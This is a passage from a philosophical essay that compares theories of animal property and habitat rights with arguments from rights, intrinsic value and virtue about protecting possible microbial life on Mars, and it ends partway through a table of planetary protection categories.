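Using an animal harms it if the use causes suffering or death, and Cochrane thinks sentient animals have an interest in continuing to live. This view would rule out meat farming and painful experiments, but permit a farm that took milk and eggs from animals that lived well and died naturally. Francione objects that even this farm uses animals as mere means. Cochrane replies that people use one another as means all the time. A patient does nothing wrong by using a doctor at her surgery, but would be wrong to demand a cure while the doctor is playing with her family in the park, as if she existed only to treat patients. Transferring an animal to a new owner harms a calf taken too early from its mother, but may help an animal in a bad home, as adoption helps an orphan.

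Cochrane and Francione are partly addressing different questions. Cochrane has shown that it's possible to own some animals without wronging them. Francione could accept this and still predict that lawmakers who face a large industry will go on calling its practices necessary. A ban on one luxury food, foie gras, is weak evidence against that prediction, because a country gives up much less by banning it than it would by banning cheap chicken. Recent legal work tends to support Cochrane on the conceptual point. Schindler (2025), in *Progressive Property and Animal Law*, argues that animals can be property and still have rights, and that courts in several successful animal cases have implicitly relied on a more flexible idea of property.

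Cochrane's tests apply to beings with interests. A microbe has no plans, fears or companions to miss, so keeping it in a laboratory tube does not frustrate it as a trap frustrates a fox. If owning a Martian microbe would be wrong, the reason must be something other than its interest in liberty.

### Habitat and basic needs

The Australian philosopher John Hadley proposes in *Animal Property Rights* (2015) that wild animals should be property owners. He bases their claim on need, since they can't feed themselves without a habitat. Their territorial behaviour would determine the extent of their property, which is roughly how governments already draw protection zones for vulnerable species. A human guardian would act for them, as guardians do for people with cognitive impairments. Landholders whose plans put the animals at risk would have to negotiate with the guardian in good faith.

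This is a much weaker right than Ada's in Whiteacre. If beavers lived on her stream, she and the beavers would both have property in the land. She could still build there, and the guardian could not evict her, but she might have to leave the beavers part of the bank.

Josh Milburn (2017), in *Nonhuman animals as property holders*, finds two arguments in Hadley's book. One is an appeal to consistency. Societies give people property rights on the strength of fairly weak interests, and an animal's interest in meeting its basic needs is at least as important, so it should also be enough. The other goes through rights of use:

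1. Wild animals have an interest in using the natural goods of their territory to meet their needs and those of their young.
2. A strong enough interest in something grounds a right to it, unless something weightier stands in the way.
3. This interest is strong enough, so the animals have a right to use those goods.
4. Whoever has a right to use natural goods "logically" has a property right in them.

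Step 4 is the weak one. In *John Hadley*, a review of the book, Milburn (2017) writes that a person can have a right to use a public footpath across a farm without owning any of the farm, and that everyone may use air and sunlight without owning them. Hadley's animals have more than a liberty to use the land, because the landholder owes them a duty to take their needs into account. But as with the sleeper in the tent, having a claim about a place is not the same as owning it. Milburn suspects that "property" here is shorthand for a system that protects access to habitat.

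The theory also has odd results in towns. Hadley thinks it would be arbitrary to give a black kite rights in the tree where it nests but none in a communication tower. Milburn wonders whether gulls would have rights in the bins they feed from, in which case their guardian might have to demand that people keep leaving litter out.

*Animal Kingdoms* (Cooke, 2017) bases animals' right to their habitat on a fuller theory of animal rights. Some animals have an interest in living that is strong enough to give others a duty not to kill them. Steve Cooke argues that this interest also creates a duty not to take away what they need to live, which for some animals includes their territory. He argues similarly for animals that could survive elsewhere but would fare badly. He concludes that both groups have a right to their habitat, which the law should protect by giving them collective property in it,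 mainly a right to use it. If people seriously and systematically violate that right, the animals gain a right to secede, which would remove their habitat from the state's control and make them sovereign over it.

Milburn raises a problem for rights that rest only on an interest in using land. Suppose a developer wants to build on a field where rabbits live. Even if the rabbits have a clever and well-informed guardian, the developer can shoot the rabbits. Dead rabbits have no interest in the field, so building there would no longer violate anyone's right. The theory would then give developers a reason to kill animals they might otherwise have spared.

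Milburn (2020) reports two replies in a later encyclopedia entry, *Animal property rights*. Hadley answers that the objection overlooks the good faith that his system requires of landholders, and Bradshaw says that it shows the need for further laws. Bradshaw's reply seems better, because owners need their rights most against people who act in bad faith. The objection is less of a problem for Cooke, whose argument starts from a duty not to kill. In the human case, a developer would gain nothing by killing Ada, because Whiteacre would pass to her heirs under what Honoré calls the incident of transmissibility. A theory of animal property needs an equivalent rule, perhaps one that makes the whole group and its descendants the owner.

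On Mars, even that would fail if settlers wiped out the entire microbial population. A duty of good faith would not prevent this, because they might do it by accident before anyone had detected the microbes.

### Beavers and the labour theory

Hadley rejects labour as a ground for animal property, and Milburn thinks he does so too quickly. The philosopher James Rachels observed in 1989 that a squirrel gathering nuts does just what Locke's acorn gatherer does. Locke would have denied that the squirrel owns the nuts, since he counted the work of a man's horse towards the man's own property. But Milburn asks whether people who accept the labour theory today can consistently exclude animals. Beavers select and fell trees, drag the logs, dig canals, and build and repair dams of wood, stone and packed earth. On the labour theory, a person who did this with unowned materials would own the result.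 Milburn takes no position on whether Locke's theory is correct, but defends extending it to animals against four objections.

Hadley worries that a labour theory of property requires animals to own themselves, which few people now believe they do. If Smith owned Jones, the fruits of Jones's labour would go to Smith. Milburn answers that the theory needs only something close to self-ownership, and that anyone who thinks animals have a right not to be property already accepts enough of it. Cochrane, however, denies that animals have any general right against being owned. On his view, a pet cat may therefore have no claim even to a ball of wool, though he might say something different about a wild beaver.

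It is harder to show that animals act on their own initiative, because they may act on instinct and be unable to choose otherwise. In that case they don't labour in the sense that matters for ownership. Milburn cites the ethologist Donald Griffin, who described beavers repairing a dam that vandals had damaged and suggested that they can find new solutions to unfamiliar problems. He also cites James and Carol Gould, who thought an animal that can mend unlikely damage probably has some picture of the finished structure. Beavers have urges they did not choose, but people do too, such as hunger.

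Milburn concedes that ants probably labour only by analogy, because they probably lack any meaningful capacity for choice. He sees a spectrum from beings that make very few choices to beings that make a great many, with no sharp line between ants and beavers. The spectrum is enough for his argument, because some animals clearly qualify. He accepts that some human beings may therefore not meet the labour theory's requirements.

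Hadley also asks whether working animals make any sacrifice. A bird building a nest gives up feeding time and may expose itself to predators, but it may never have chosen to give anything up. Milburn imagines a woodcarver so absorbed in making a flute that she notices neither hunger nor cold. She hasn't weighed the alternatives either, yet nobody would say the flute is less hers. Nor does it matter if an animal works only to survive. A castaway may build a shelter only to survive, and survival is central to Locke's theory.

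Donaldson and Kymlicka object that property rights based on animals' labour would protect too little. Owning its nest doesn't help a bird much if the nearby watering holes are polluted or tall buildings block its flight path. Milburn largely agrees. Moles spend most of their lives in tunnels they have dug, while whales keep travelling and build nothing, so the theory protects moles far better. He calls such results "features, rather than bugs", because labour theories treat people in the same way, with a stonemason's work creating property more clearly than a gymnast's. He therefore wants to combine labour-based property rights with other protections.

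In return he claims three advantages over Hadley and Cooke. Labour yields genuine property, with a right to exclude others as well as a right of use. Labour-based rights also cover more things, including the otter's rock and the squirrel's buried nuts, wherever they are, and are harder to override. Suppose a crow has collected some worthless trinkets and soon loses interest in them, while ornithologists would treasure them. If rights depend on the strength of interests, people may take the trinkets, provided they don't disturb the crow. On the labour theory, the trinkets belong to the crow until it gives them up.

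As with people, the theory works best for portable things. A beaver has a good claim to the logs in its dam. Its claim to the pond behind the dam, or to the stream that feeds the pond, is less clear and raises the same question as Nozick's fence.

### Dolphins and their waters

Dolphins build little, so a defender of dolphin property needs a theory that does not depend on building things. Connor Kianpour, in *Cetacean Property* (2020), takes one from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who thought people need property to develop as free persons. Kianpour calls his version "Hegelish", since Hegel would not have included animals. He combines ideas from three later writers. Margaret Radin distinguishes fungible property, which money can replace, from personal property, such as a long-lived-in home, which is part of who the owner is. Meir Dan-Cohen treats some possessions as lying within the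 boundaries of the self. Jeremy Waldron holds that someone acquires such a thing by changing it so that nobody can fully understand it without referring to that person's will.

Kianpour's Hegelish theory has four conditions. The thing must be part of its owner's identity, it must help the owner develop as an agent, both must hold within a particular social setting, and the owner must have deliberately modified the thing. To show the theory's appeal, he imagines two stolen paintings of equal market value. One artist spent three months on a picture in memory of a grandmother, and the other painted a crude joke in a few minutes. On this theory the first theft is much worse, and he thinks a labour theorist can't explain why.

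Kianpour then argues that dolphins qualify even on a demanding view of agency, which requires capacities such as reasoning, self-consciousness and foresight. They recognise themselves in mirrors and solve problems together. Some hunt by circling a shoal of mullet until a ring of mud rises around it, while others wait outside the ring to catch the fish that jump out. Many species return repeatedly to the same waters to feed, play and sleep. Since dolphins don't divide these waters among themselves, he attributes ownership to the group.

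Kianpour claims his account has two advantages over the labour theory. If coastal people and dolphins both use a bay and nobody knows who came first, the labour theorist can't settle the dispute, while Kianpour can ask which group's life depends more on the bay. And if each dolphin owned every litre of water it had worked on, dolphins would constantly trespass on one another. Group ownership avoids this problem.

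The evidence for agency is good, but the case for identity and modification is weaker. The mud stirred up in a hunt settles, and the water in the bay soon looks as it did before. Kianpour also says that a dolphin's habitat is an extension of itself because the dolphin could not exist without it, but the same is true of a mullet or a microbe in brine. Depending on a place is different from having it as part of one's identity, and most of what he says about the water shows dependence. Dolphins' return to particular sites is better evidence of identity, because it suggests that they care about some places more than others.

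### Land held in trust

Bradshaw asks how a legal system could make animals owners, and leaves the philosophy to others. She proposes trusts, each covering a whole ecosystem. The animals would be the beneficiaries, and human trustees would have a legal duty to look after all the creatures there, including later generations. A central body of biologists would set the rules. Trustees could sell land or resources, but only under rules that protected the animals.

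In an interview with UVA Law (2021), Bradshaw says that most American states already have laws that let pets inherit property, and that some states extend this to animals generally. Private owners in many states could therefore leave land to wildlife now. Congress could go further and make wild animals co-owners of federal land, which covers about a third of the country. Bradshaw would consider including plants.

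Her interviewer, Mike Livermore, asks what this would change, given that the government already manages much of that land for wildlife. Bradshaw answers that a later government could sell it. The American constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, so wildlife's title to the land would be harder to undo than a conservation policy. This is a strong practical argument for using the word "property" in a country where courts protect property so firmly, but it would persuade fewer people in countries where they don't.

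The owners in her proposal receive their title from a legislature or a donor, so they don't have to earn it by labour or show that they are agents. The proposal can therefore include almost any creature, but it can't show that a creature already had a claim to its land before people granted one.

### Sovereignty for wild animals

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue in *Zoopolis* (2011) that wild animals need more than property rights. They point out that European empires sometimes recognized Indigenous peoples' property but denied their sovereignty, and still oppressed them. *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns* (2013), their reply to critics, divides animals by their relation to human society. Domesticated animals should be fellow citizens, and undomesticated animals that live among people should have a status like that of resident foreigners. Wild animals should be sovereign over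 their territories, so people could not expand further into those territories and would have to stop polluting them.

Cochrane doubts that the inhabitants of a wild territory form a community that could hold sovereignty, since lions eat gazelles and the two have no common aims. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that we should ask what sovereignty is for before asking who should hold it. In their view, it protects ways of life that depend on a territory from conquest, colonisation and foreign rule. Lions and gazelles need the same savannah, so the region they share is the best unit to protect, even though it has no moral standing of its own. Human citizens can also be strangers or rivals and still need the same country.

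Cochrane thinks that everyone, human or animal, should be free to move across the Earth, and that nobody may claim exclusive possession of territory. Donaldson and Kymlicka say this would be a disaster for most wild animals. A Spanish hogfish on the Belize barrier reef can live only in places like the reef, so it would gain nothing from a right to live anywhere, while people would gain a right to move into its habitat.

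A reef makes no rules, so Donaldson and Kymlicka use "sovereignty" mainly to mean the protection that borders give, which in Hohfeld's terms is closer to a set of claims and immunities than to a power. They concede that self-government, the other part of sovereignty, fits social species with few offspring better than it fits most animals. They also oppose large-scale rescue of wild animals. Stopping falcons from eating songbirds, for example, would mean confining both. They compare the wild to a country with a high murder rate, which other states still may not take over.

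### Four organisms

These theories agree on easy cases, so it helps to apply them to four very different organisms: a beaver in a family group on a wild stream, a dolphin that returns each year to the same bay, an ant in a forest colony, and a microbe in brine under a Martian crater. The table shows which of the theories' conditions each would meet.

| Theory and its conditions | Beaver | Dolphin | Ant | Martian microbe |
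|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadley: an interest in using a territory to meet basic needs | Meets it | Meets it | Has needs, but perhaps no interests | Has needs, but probably no interests |
| Cooke: dependence on a habitat, and an interest in living or faring well | Meets both | Meets both | Depends on its habitat; interest doubtful | Depends on its habitat; probably no interest |
| Milburn: authority over itself, initiative, and work on unowned things | Meets all three | Has the first two, but leaves little lasting work | Works, probably without initiative | Alters its surroundings without initiative |
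| Kianpour: identity, agency, social setting, deliberate modification | Builds and is social; identity and demanding agency uncertain | Meets all four, on Kianpour's reading | Builds and is social; lacks agency and identity | At most alters its surroundings |
| Bradshaw: a grant of property in law | Could receive one | Could receive one | Could share in one | Could receive one only if somebody had title to give |
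| Donaldson and Kymlicka: an interest in a way of life tied to a territory | Meets it | Meets it | Doubtful alone, but its forest qualifies | Probably none, and no neighbours that qualify |

The beaver fares well under almost every theory. Milburn gives it a dam and a lodge that nobody else may take, while Hadley has a guardian negotiate on its behalf over a whole stretch of stream. For the dolphin, nearly everything depends on whether one follows Milburn, who gives it almost no property, or Kianpour, who gives its group the bay.

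Ants dig nests, store food and defend their ground. If a labour theory of ownership did not require initiative, ants would own a great deal, and so would microbes. If living things made the manganese oxide in the Martian meteorite, they changed the rock of Mars more than any person has. On Earth, photosynthetic microbes put oxygen into the air, so a labour theory that ignored choice would give their descendants a claim to the atmosphere. This is a good reason to require initiative, even though the requirement excludes ants.

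Whether a microbe has interests depends on what counts as an interest. Cochrane uses the word for sentient animals, whose lives can go well or badly from their own point of view. Someone might argue that a microbe also has interests, because brine is good for it and bleach is bad for it. That disagreement is about moral standing. If the microbe does have interests, it passes Hadley's and Cooke's tests, but it still fails Milburn's and Kianpour's because it makes no choices.

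Ants and microbes differ in the last row. Donaldson and Kymlicka would protect a forest for the sake of its deer and birds, and the ants would benefit whether or not they had interests of their own. Microbes on Earth benefit in the same way, but a Mars with only microbes has no animals whose interests would bring the microbes under the same protection.

### How much of Mars would the Martians own?

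Read literally, then, Sagan's sentence has little support from these theories if the Martians are "only microbes". It would have more if they were beavers. Beavers living in a Martian valley with a stream and trees would own their dam on Milburn's theory, have rights in the stream on Hadley's and Cooke's, and be sovereign over the valley on Donaldson and Kymlicka's. But none of these rights would apply against settlers on the far side of the planet, where no beaver had ever been.

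An inhabitant of one part of a planet doesn't own the whole planet just because nobody else lives there. If ownership is based on need, any microbes on Mars could own all of it only if they lived throughout the planet, perhaps deep in the rock, or if life in one place depended on conditions across the whole planet. Nobody knows whether either is true.

People could instead decide to give Mars to its microbes. Congress can make wild horses co-owners of land in Montana because the United States owns that land. Article II stops any country from owning Mars, so no country could put it into a trust by itself, but countries might agree to create one by treaty. Bradshaw suggests that countries could similarly agree to transfer the high seas to the animals that live there.

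Such a treaty would make Sagan's sentence true in law. But the microbes would own Mars because people had chosen to give it to them, whereas Sagan wrote as if finding them would be enough. Bradshaw's model would also have to change, because her trustees may sell land when the rules allow it, and Sagan wanted people to leave Mars alone.

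## What do rights and intrinsic value explain without ownership?

Theories of property don't easily explain why merely finding microbes on Mars would oblige people to leave the planet alone. But people have many duties that don't depend on ownership, such as the duty not to drive over someone sleeping in a tent.

People who want to protect Mars without naming an owner have appealed to the rights of Martian life, the value of the planet itself, the character of anyone who would remake it, and rules of conduct that most people already accept. All of these are reasons not to carelessly destroy native microbes. They have different implications for a lifeless Mars, and for whether people should ever change the planet for the microbes' sake.

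### A right to go on existing

According to Reason's *Does Mars Have Rights?*, Christopher McKay, a NASA planetary scientist, was the first person to ask whether Mars has rights, in a 1990 essay. McKay holds that Martian life has a right to continue "even if its extinction would benefit the biota of Earth". In *Do no harm to life on Mars?*, Smith (2016) quotes and criticises this passage. McKay adds that this right obliges people to help Martian life become diverse and stable across the whole planet.

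The second claim might require people to change the climate of Mars for the benefit of its microbes, whereas Sagan's rule would have them do nothing with the planet. If Mars has life, Smith writes, it is almost certainly microbial and surviving precariously in underground water. Helping it to spread would probably mean warming the planet. In *On the Moral Permissibility of Terraforming*, Schwartz (2012) describes how people might do this by darkening the polar ice with dust so that it absorbed more sunlight. Frozen carbon dioxide would turn to gas and trap heat, which would release more carbon dioxide. For Schwartz this is the first stage of terraforming, which means re-engineering a planet so that life from Earth can live there. Later stages would bring in water by crashing icy asteroids into Mars, and use engineered bacteria to make oxygen. McKay's chapter *Planetary ecosynthesis on Mars*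 (2010) connects the subject with restoration ecology, the repair of damaged ecosystems.

The best-known reason for doubting that microbes can have rights comes from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg. In "The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations" (1974), he argued that only beings capable of having interests can have rights. A guardian who claims a right for another being must represent its interests, which is impossible if it has none. A right also exists for its holder's sake, so the holder must be able to benefit. Feinberg thought interests require wants, aims or at least some rudimentary awareness. Dogs therefore have interests, but plants do not, because a plant needs sunlight only in the way that a car needs oil. The same reasoning applies to a microbe's need for brine.

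Feinberg thought that a species has no interests, and so no rights, because only individual animals want anything. But he also thought that people owe it to future generations to preserve species.

McKay could adopt the broader view, on which even a microbe has interests. But if every Martian microbe has a right to live, so does every microbe on Earth, and people violate millions of rights whenever they brush their teeth. McKay avoids this result if the right belongs to Martian life as a whole, as his concern for global diversity suggests. The holder would then be a lineage, however, and a lineage has no desires, so Feinberg's principle excludes it too.

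According to a profile from Santa Clara University, McKay upholds the sanctity of Martian life whatever its origin, but a "second genesis", meaning life that began separately from Earth's, may command more respect. Rights don't usually work this way, since a child with a twin has the same rights as any other child. If a separate origin matters so much, the reason is probably what the microbes add to the universe, which is a point about value. McKay makes a similar argument elsewhere. Likavčan (2025), in *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?*, quotes his proposal that the long-term goal of astrobiology, the study of life in the universe, should be to make life richer and more diverse.

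### Value in communities and in canyons

A defender of intrinsic value doesn't have to identify a rights holder, because people may have a duty not to wreck a canyon even if they owe that duty to no one.

If microbes have intrinsic value, brushing one's teeth seems wrong. Stoner (2017) explains in *Humans Should Not Colonize Mars* how the British astrobiologist Charles Cockell avoids this problem. Cockell thinks that an individual microbe has intrinsic value only in theory, while the value of a microbial community should guide what people do. He adapts the land ethic of the American ecologist Aldo Leopold, who judged actions by whether they preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community", and concludes that people have a duty to preserve Mars.

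Leopold's principle applies to Mars only if Mars has life because, as Schwartz points out, a sterile planet contains no biotic community. People who care most about the diversity of life might even have a reason to terraform a sterile Mars rather than preserve it, since terraforming would give life another place to spread.

Holmes Rolston, an American environmental philosopher, extends intrinsic value to things that were never alive. According to Schwartz, Rolston sees nature as a creative but not conscious system that produces stars, comets, planets and rivers as well as organisms. Rolston calls its achievements "formed integrities" and thinks that destroying one is wrong unless something outweighs the loss. He thinks people should respect places in space that seem to deserve a name of their own, are exotic extremes, have an eventful history, are beautiful, can change the values of the people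 who go there, or are places where nature is or could be creative. Mars seems to meet all of these criteria.

Schwartz objects to each of Rolston's guidelines. One objection is that people name almost anything, including the student section of a Michigan basketball arena. This is fairly weak, because Rolston treats the urge to name a place as a fallible sign that it stands out, and the arena can be an exception. Schwartz also argues that Mars is probably ordinary in a universe with so many planets. By that reasoning the Grand Canyon is probably ordinary too, but few people would accept this as a reason to fill it in.

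The objection about history is better. If explorers discovered that an extinct alien race had terraformed Mars, they would probably find the planet's history more interesting. Schwartz asks why human terraforming should be any different. Schwartz concedes that it could destroy the evidence of earlier periods, but that is a reason to study Mars first.

The guideline about creativity raises the hardest problem. If an asteroid were about to hit the Earth and wipe out most species, Rolston's respect for active creativity would favour deflecting it. His respect for potential creativity might favour letting it strike, because new forms of life would follow, as mammals flourished after the dinosaurs. Schwartz finds nothing in Rolston's view that settles which matters more. The same difficulty arises if Mars has microbes, because warming the planet might help them to spread but would also melt ancient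 ice and alter landscapes that Rolston wants people to respect. Anyone who says both the microbes and the landscape have intrinsic value still has to explain how to weigh them against each other.

### Can a lifeless planet have moral status?

Keekok Lee, a philosopher who wrote about terraforming in the 1990s, argues that life is the wrong place to start. She thinks that a planet has value independently of people if three things are true of it:

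1. It did not come into existence, and does not continue to exist, to serve human purposes.
2. It is autonomous, in the sense that it can exist and function without human help.
3. People depend on it, while it does not depend on them.

Lee infers that people should approach Mars with awe and humility, which means keeping a respectful distance. She permits research, but only as much as people need to understand the planet. In *An Exploration of Environmental Values in Outer Space*, Lindquist (2022) thinks that even the Moon landings might be wrong by this standard, since the astronauts planted a flag and took samples.

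Mars clearly meets the first two conditions. Lee argues that it meets the third because its gravity helps keep the Earth from moving closer to the Sun, where it might become too hot for human life. Schwartz replies that this gives people a reason not to blow Mars up, but that human life doesn't depend on the Martian air or soil, which a terraformer would change. Schwartz also denies that we should always leave awe-inspiring things alone, since the world economy is vast, complex and delicate, and governments rightly interfere with it. Lindquist answers that the economy fails Lee's first condition because people made it for human purposes. That is a fair reply to the example, but it doesn't explain why awe should rule out interfering with a planet.

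Lindquist has his own objection to Lee's second condition. People rely on other people to survive, so they aren't autonomous in her sense. A theory that values Mars for its independence from humans therefore needs another explanation of why humans are valuable.

He keeps a version of Lee's first condition and replaces the other two. On his account, something has moral status if, and only if, it meets both of these conditions:

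1. **No governing external purpose.** It did not come into existence, and does not continue to exist, to serve human purposes that govern what it is.
2. **Non-fungibility.** It is irreplaceable, so that nothing else, of the same kind or another, could properly take its place.

The word "governing" deals with animals that people have designed. Genetic engineers have produced cows whose milk contains a protein for human use. Lee counts these cows as artefacts. Lindquist replies that such a cow still has a life and aims of its own, and that producing the protein is only one fact about it.

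Almost anything can be irreplaceable in some situation. If only one pen were left in the world and somebody needed a letter in ink, the pen would be irreplaceable for that purpose. Lindquist thinks moral status can't depend on such accidents, so he borrows an idea from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who held that people should cherish particular valuable things and not merely the amount of value in the world. On this view, it would be wrong to destroy a good painting just to make a slightly better one. Lindquist argues that Mars has aesthetic and historical value, that people should value Mars itself as the particular thing that has this value, and that even a more beautiful terraformed Mars would not make up for the loss of the present one.

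Each condition excludes something. Van Gogh's *Starry Night* is irreplaceable, but he made it for human purposes, so it lacks moral status, although people have other strong reasons to preserve it. A wild oak usually meets the first condition but fails the second, because another oak would do as well. People and other conscious animals meet both, since each has a point of view that nobody else could have. Lindquist thinks ecosystems meet both too. He doesn't discuss Martian microbes in detail, but presumably a single microbe would be as replaceable as an oak, while the whole lineage would not.

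This account is ingenious, but it may include too much. An unusually beautiful natural arch in a desert has no outside purpose and is irreplaceable, so it seems to have moral status too. Most people would find it strange to say that someone who knocked it down had wronged the arch. But Lindquist defines moral status as being something people must take into account in moral decisions, which is weaker than being something they can wrong, and this makes the result about the arch much less strange. It also means that his argument, if it works, shows that people have duties regarding Mars but not that Mars has a claim against them.

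Those duties have limits, since Lindquist concludes only that terraforming is wrong unless people have strong enough reasons for it. He doubts that economic development is a strong enough reason, but allows that imminent extinction might be. He also doesn't want to keep everyone off Mars, and discusses creating parks there and designing any stations or settlements to respect the planet's wildness.

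### The character of the terraformers

The philosopher Robert Sparrow agrees that terraforming Mars would be wrong but distrusts claims about the intrinsic value of rocks. In *The ethics of terraforming* (1999), he asks what terraforming would reveal about the people who did it. He uses agent-based virtue ethics, a theory in which an act is right or wrong because of the character it shows. For example, making other people happy is good because it is the sort of thing benevolent people do. Sparrow finds two vices in terraforming, aesthetic insensitivity and hubris, and calls it "arrogant vandalism".

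The first vice is a failure to respond to beauty. In the Nautilus essay *The Argument Against Terraforming Mars*, Sparrow (2016) gives the example of Olympus Mons, a volcano more than thirteen miles high and the tallest known on any planet. People who would alter such a landscape for their own convenience show this vice, even if nobody ever misses the view.

He uses "hubris" to mean two things. One is overreaching in a way that invites disaster, because terraforming might leave Mars with a poisonous atmosphere or endless typhoons. The other is refusing to stay within limits that suit human beings. He argues that a species' proper place is where it can flourish without too much struggle, so Mars isn't the proper place for people if they need space suits to visit it and must rebuild it to stay.

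Schwartz replies that Mars already has an atmosphere that would kill people, so a failed attempt wouldn't make it much worse for them. That is true for people, but a failed attempt could still destroy native life or a beautiful landscape. Schwartz's reply about humanity's proper place is more convincing. Much of the Earth is deadly without clothing, heating or stored food, and people made it habitable by changing it. If they weren't guilty of hubris when they settled the Arctic, it's hard to see why needing more equipment would make them guilty on Mars.

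Schwartz also thinks Sparrow has reintroduced the problem of intrinsic value. If ignoring the beauty of Mars is a vice, then Mars must be beautiful whether or not the terraformers think so. Sparrow admits that his argument works best with an objective account of beauty. But it requires less than Schwartz suggests, because people can recognise a philistine who paves over a garden without agreeing on a theory of beauty, or on whether one garden is more beautiful than another.

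This approach judges the people more directly than it protects the place, which is its main limit. In the later essay, Sparrow objects to those who proceed recklessly and glory in their own power, and says that people should deal with the warming they have caused on Earth before they warm Mars. It would be hard to accuse terraformers of recklessness or of glorying in their power if they had done so, loved the Martian landscape, and altered it with regret because they saw no other way to save a dying population. The landscape would still be just as badly damaged. McKay's project is also a difficult case, because people who warmed a planet for the sake of microbes might be acting out of generosity.

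### Rules that people already accept

Stoner objects to resting a practical conclusion on a theory like Sparrow's. To accept Sparrow's conclusion about terraforming, readers must first accept agent-based virtue ethics, and hardly any do, even among moral philosophers, so the premise is more controversial than the question it is meant to settle. Stoner makes the same objection to theories of intrinsic value, and thinks people could agree about mining the Moon more easily than about any of these theories. He therefore starts with judgements about ordinary cases and draws two principles from them. Like Lindquist's conclusion, these principles hold unless something more important outweighs them.

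He calls the first the principle of scientific conservation. People may study something by destructive or very invasive methods only if this doesn't threaten its value, scientific or otherwise, and no adequate gentler method exists. In 1964 Donald Currey, a graduate student, was taking a core from an old bristlecone pine in Nevada when his drill stuck, so he cut the tree down to retrieve the drill. He counted 4,844 rings and realised he had killed the oldest known organism on Earth. The public was outraged. Archaeologists have changed their methods for similar reasons. In 1908 Margaret Murray unwrapped a mummy before a packed hall in Manchester, but today's researchers can usually learn what they need from a scan.

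Stoner argues that a colony on Mars would violate both parts of the principle. Human bodies carry bacteria, yeast and fungi, and some organisms from Earth are very tough. In experiments on the outside of the International Space Station, spores of a common soil fungus remained viable for nearly two years. If such organisms spread on Mars, scientists might never be able to tell whether the planet had life of its own. A gentler method is also available. People can send well-cleaned robots, which are slower than astronauts but far cheaper, and crews in orbit around Mars could control them without landing.

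The second principle concerns wilderness. Stoner describes a canoeist who sinks a plastic bottle in a remote lake where nobody will find it, and some Boy Scout leaders who pushed over a balancing rock in Goblin Valley, Utah, in 2013. He also imagines cavers who smash every crystal in a lifeless cave so remote that no one else will ever see it. Their act still seems wrong, so harm to other people or to ecosystems can't be the whole explanation. Stoner proposes that visitors to a wilderness should tread lightly enough that, after a suitable time, it is indistinguishable from how it would have been without them. A colony that introduced new life would permanently fail this test, and so would McKay's project of warming the planet, however much it benefited the microbes.

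The three cases may not support so broad a principle. The canoeist, the scout leaders and the cavers all do damage for no good reason, so people may be reacting to its pointlessness rather than its permanence. Sparrow could explain the reaction as a judgement about vandals. Every old town stands on former wilderness, and most people don't think its founders did wrong by leaving a lasting trace. Stoner can answer that the founders needed somewhere to live, and that a good enough reason overrides the principle, as it would if rescuers had to land a helicopter in a protected forest to save stranded children. The disagreement is then about whether people have a good enough reason to settle Mars.

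Stoner's argument also depends on the premise that colonists would contaminate Mars. Two scientists, Alberto Fairén and Dirk Schulze-Makuch, dispute this. They argue that if Earth's microbes can survive on Mars, meteorites have probably already carried some there, and if they can't, conditions there will kill any that colonists bring. Stoner thinks they are probably wrong, but argues that even if they are right, his principles rule out terraforming and make protecting Mars a condition on everything colonists do there.

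### The argument against "Mariomania"

Smith calls the position he finds in Sagan and McKay "Mariomania." He asks readers to imagine that Mars has only microbial life, that scientists have long studied it and answered their most pressing questions, and that people could now do something, such as terraforming or strip mining, that would greatly benefit humanity but badly harm or destroy the microbes.

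1. Human beings have especially high moral value, so people have a clear obligation to serve human interests.
2. It is unclear whether Martian microbes have any moral value apart from their usefulness to people. If they have some, it is much less than a human being's.
3. Changing Mars could benefit humanity enormously, for instance by creating a second Earth.
4. People should therefore compromise where they can, but if they must choose, they should favour humans.

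Hardly anyone would deny that human beings have a high value, but the first premise fails to distinguish between very different human interests. Someone can think that a person matters much more than a dog and still think it wrong to kill the dog to save the price of a kennel. The high value of human beings gives great weight to their survival, but not the same weight to their wish for cheaper metal.

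The second premise is very plausible if it compares one microbe with one person. Smith points out that few thoughtful people would flip a coin to decide between saving a human and saving an animal, and the case for choosing the human over a microbe is stronger still. But destroying life on Mars would end an entire lineage, perhaps the only other one that people will ever find. Cockell holds that a microbial community's value isn't the sum of its members' values, so the tiny value of each microbe doesn't settle how much the community is worth. Smith could reply that even a whole lineage of microbes matters less than human lives, and he is probably right if lives are at stake.

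Stoner argues most forcefully about the third premise. He complains that Smith doesn't identify any actual use of Mars that would justify destroying its microbes, and says a "promissory note" can't override a moral principle. He also doubts that people need Mars for the purposes they usually mention. Asteroids would be a cheaper source of minerals, since a mining company wouldn't have to lift the cargo off a planet. Defence against asteroids, along with stores of seeds and knowledge, would protect humanity better than a colony. Even after an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, the Earth would still have oxygen, a survivable air pressure and a magnetic field that blocks radiation, all of which Mars lacks. This also weakens the argument from survival that Milligan examined, at least while the Earth remains better suited to people than anywhere else.

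If Stoner is right about the alternatives, people don't yet have to make the choice in Smith's conclusion. Smith's argument still works against a right that nothing can outweigh. McKay says that Martian life may continue even at the expense of life on Earth, and Smith compares such rules to the Prime Directive in *Star Trek*, which forbids interference with alien cultures and leads one crew to withhold the cure for a plague. But the argument is much weaker against Lindquist and Stoner, who already accept that a good enough reason could justify changing Mars.

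Smith also concedes that his argument doesn't allow anyone to do whatever they like to Mars, and that the microbes would be immensely valuable for people to study. He therefore wants a strong precautionary principle in people's first dealings with the planet. This protection rests on what the microbes can teach, so it would weaken as scientists learned more, and in Smith's example they have already learned most of what they urgently wanted to know. On Cockell's view, the duty to the microbial community would stay just as strong however much scientists learned.

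### What planetary protection covers

Space agencies already take precautions called planetary protection. The Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid the "harmful contamination" of other worlds and harm to the Earth's environment from material brought from space. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, sets the detailed policy, which the American, European and Japanese space agencies use as their baseline. As Likavčan described it in August 2025, the policy divides missions into five categories.

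| Category | Missions | Examples of targets | Level of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Any outbound mission | Some asteroids | Low, since these bodies have little bearing on the search for life |
| II | Any outbound mission | The Moon, Venus, comets, Titan | Low, with only a remote chance of spoiling research into life's origins |
| III | Flybys and orbiters | Mars, Europa, Enceladus | Lower than for landers, but a crash could carry microbes down |
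| IV | Landers and probes | Mars, Europa, Enceladus | High, because the spacecraft touches a place that might have life |
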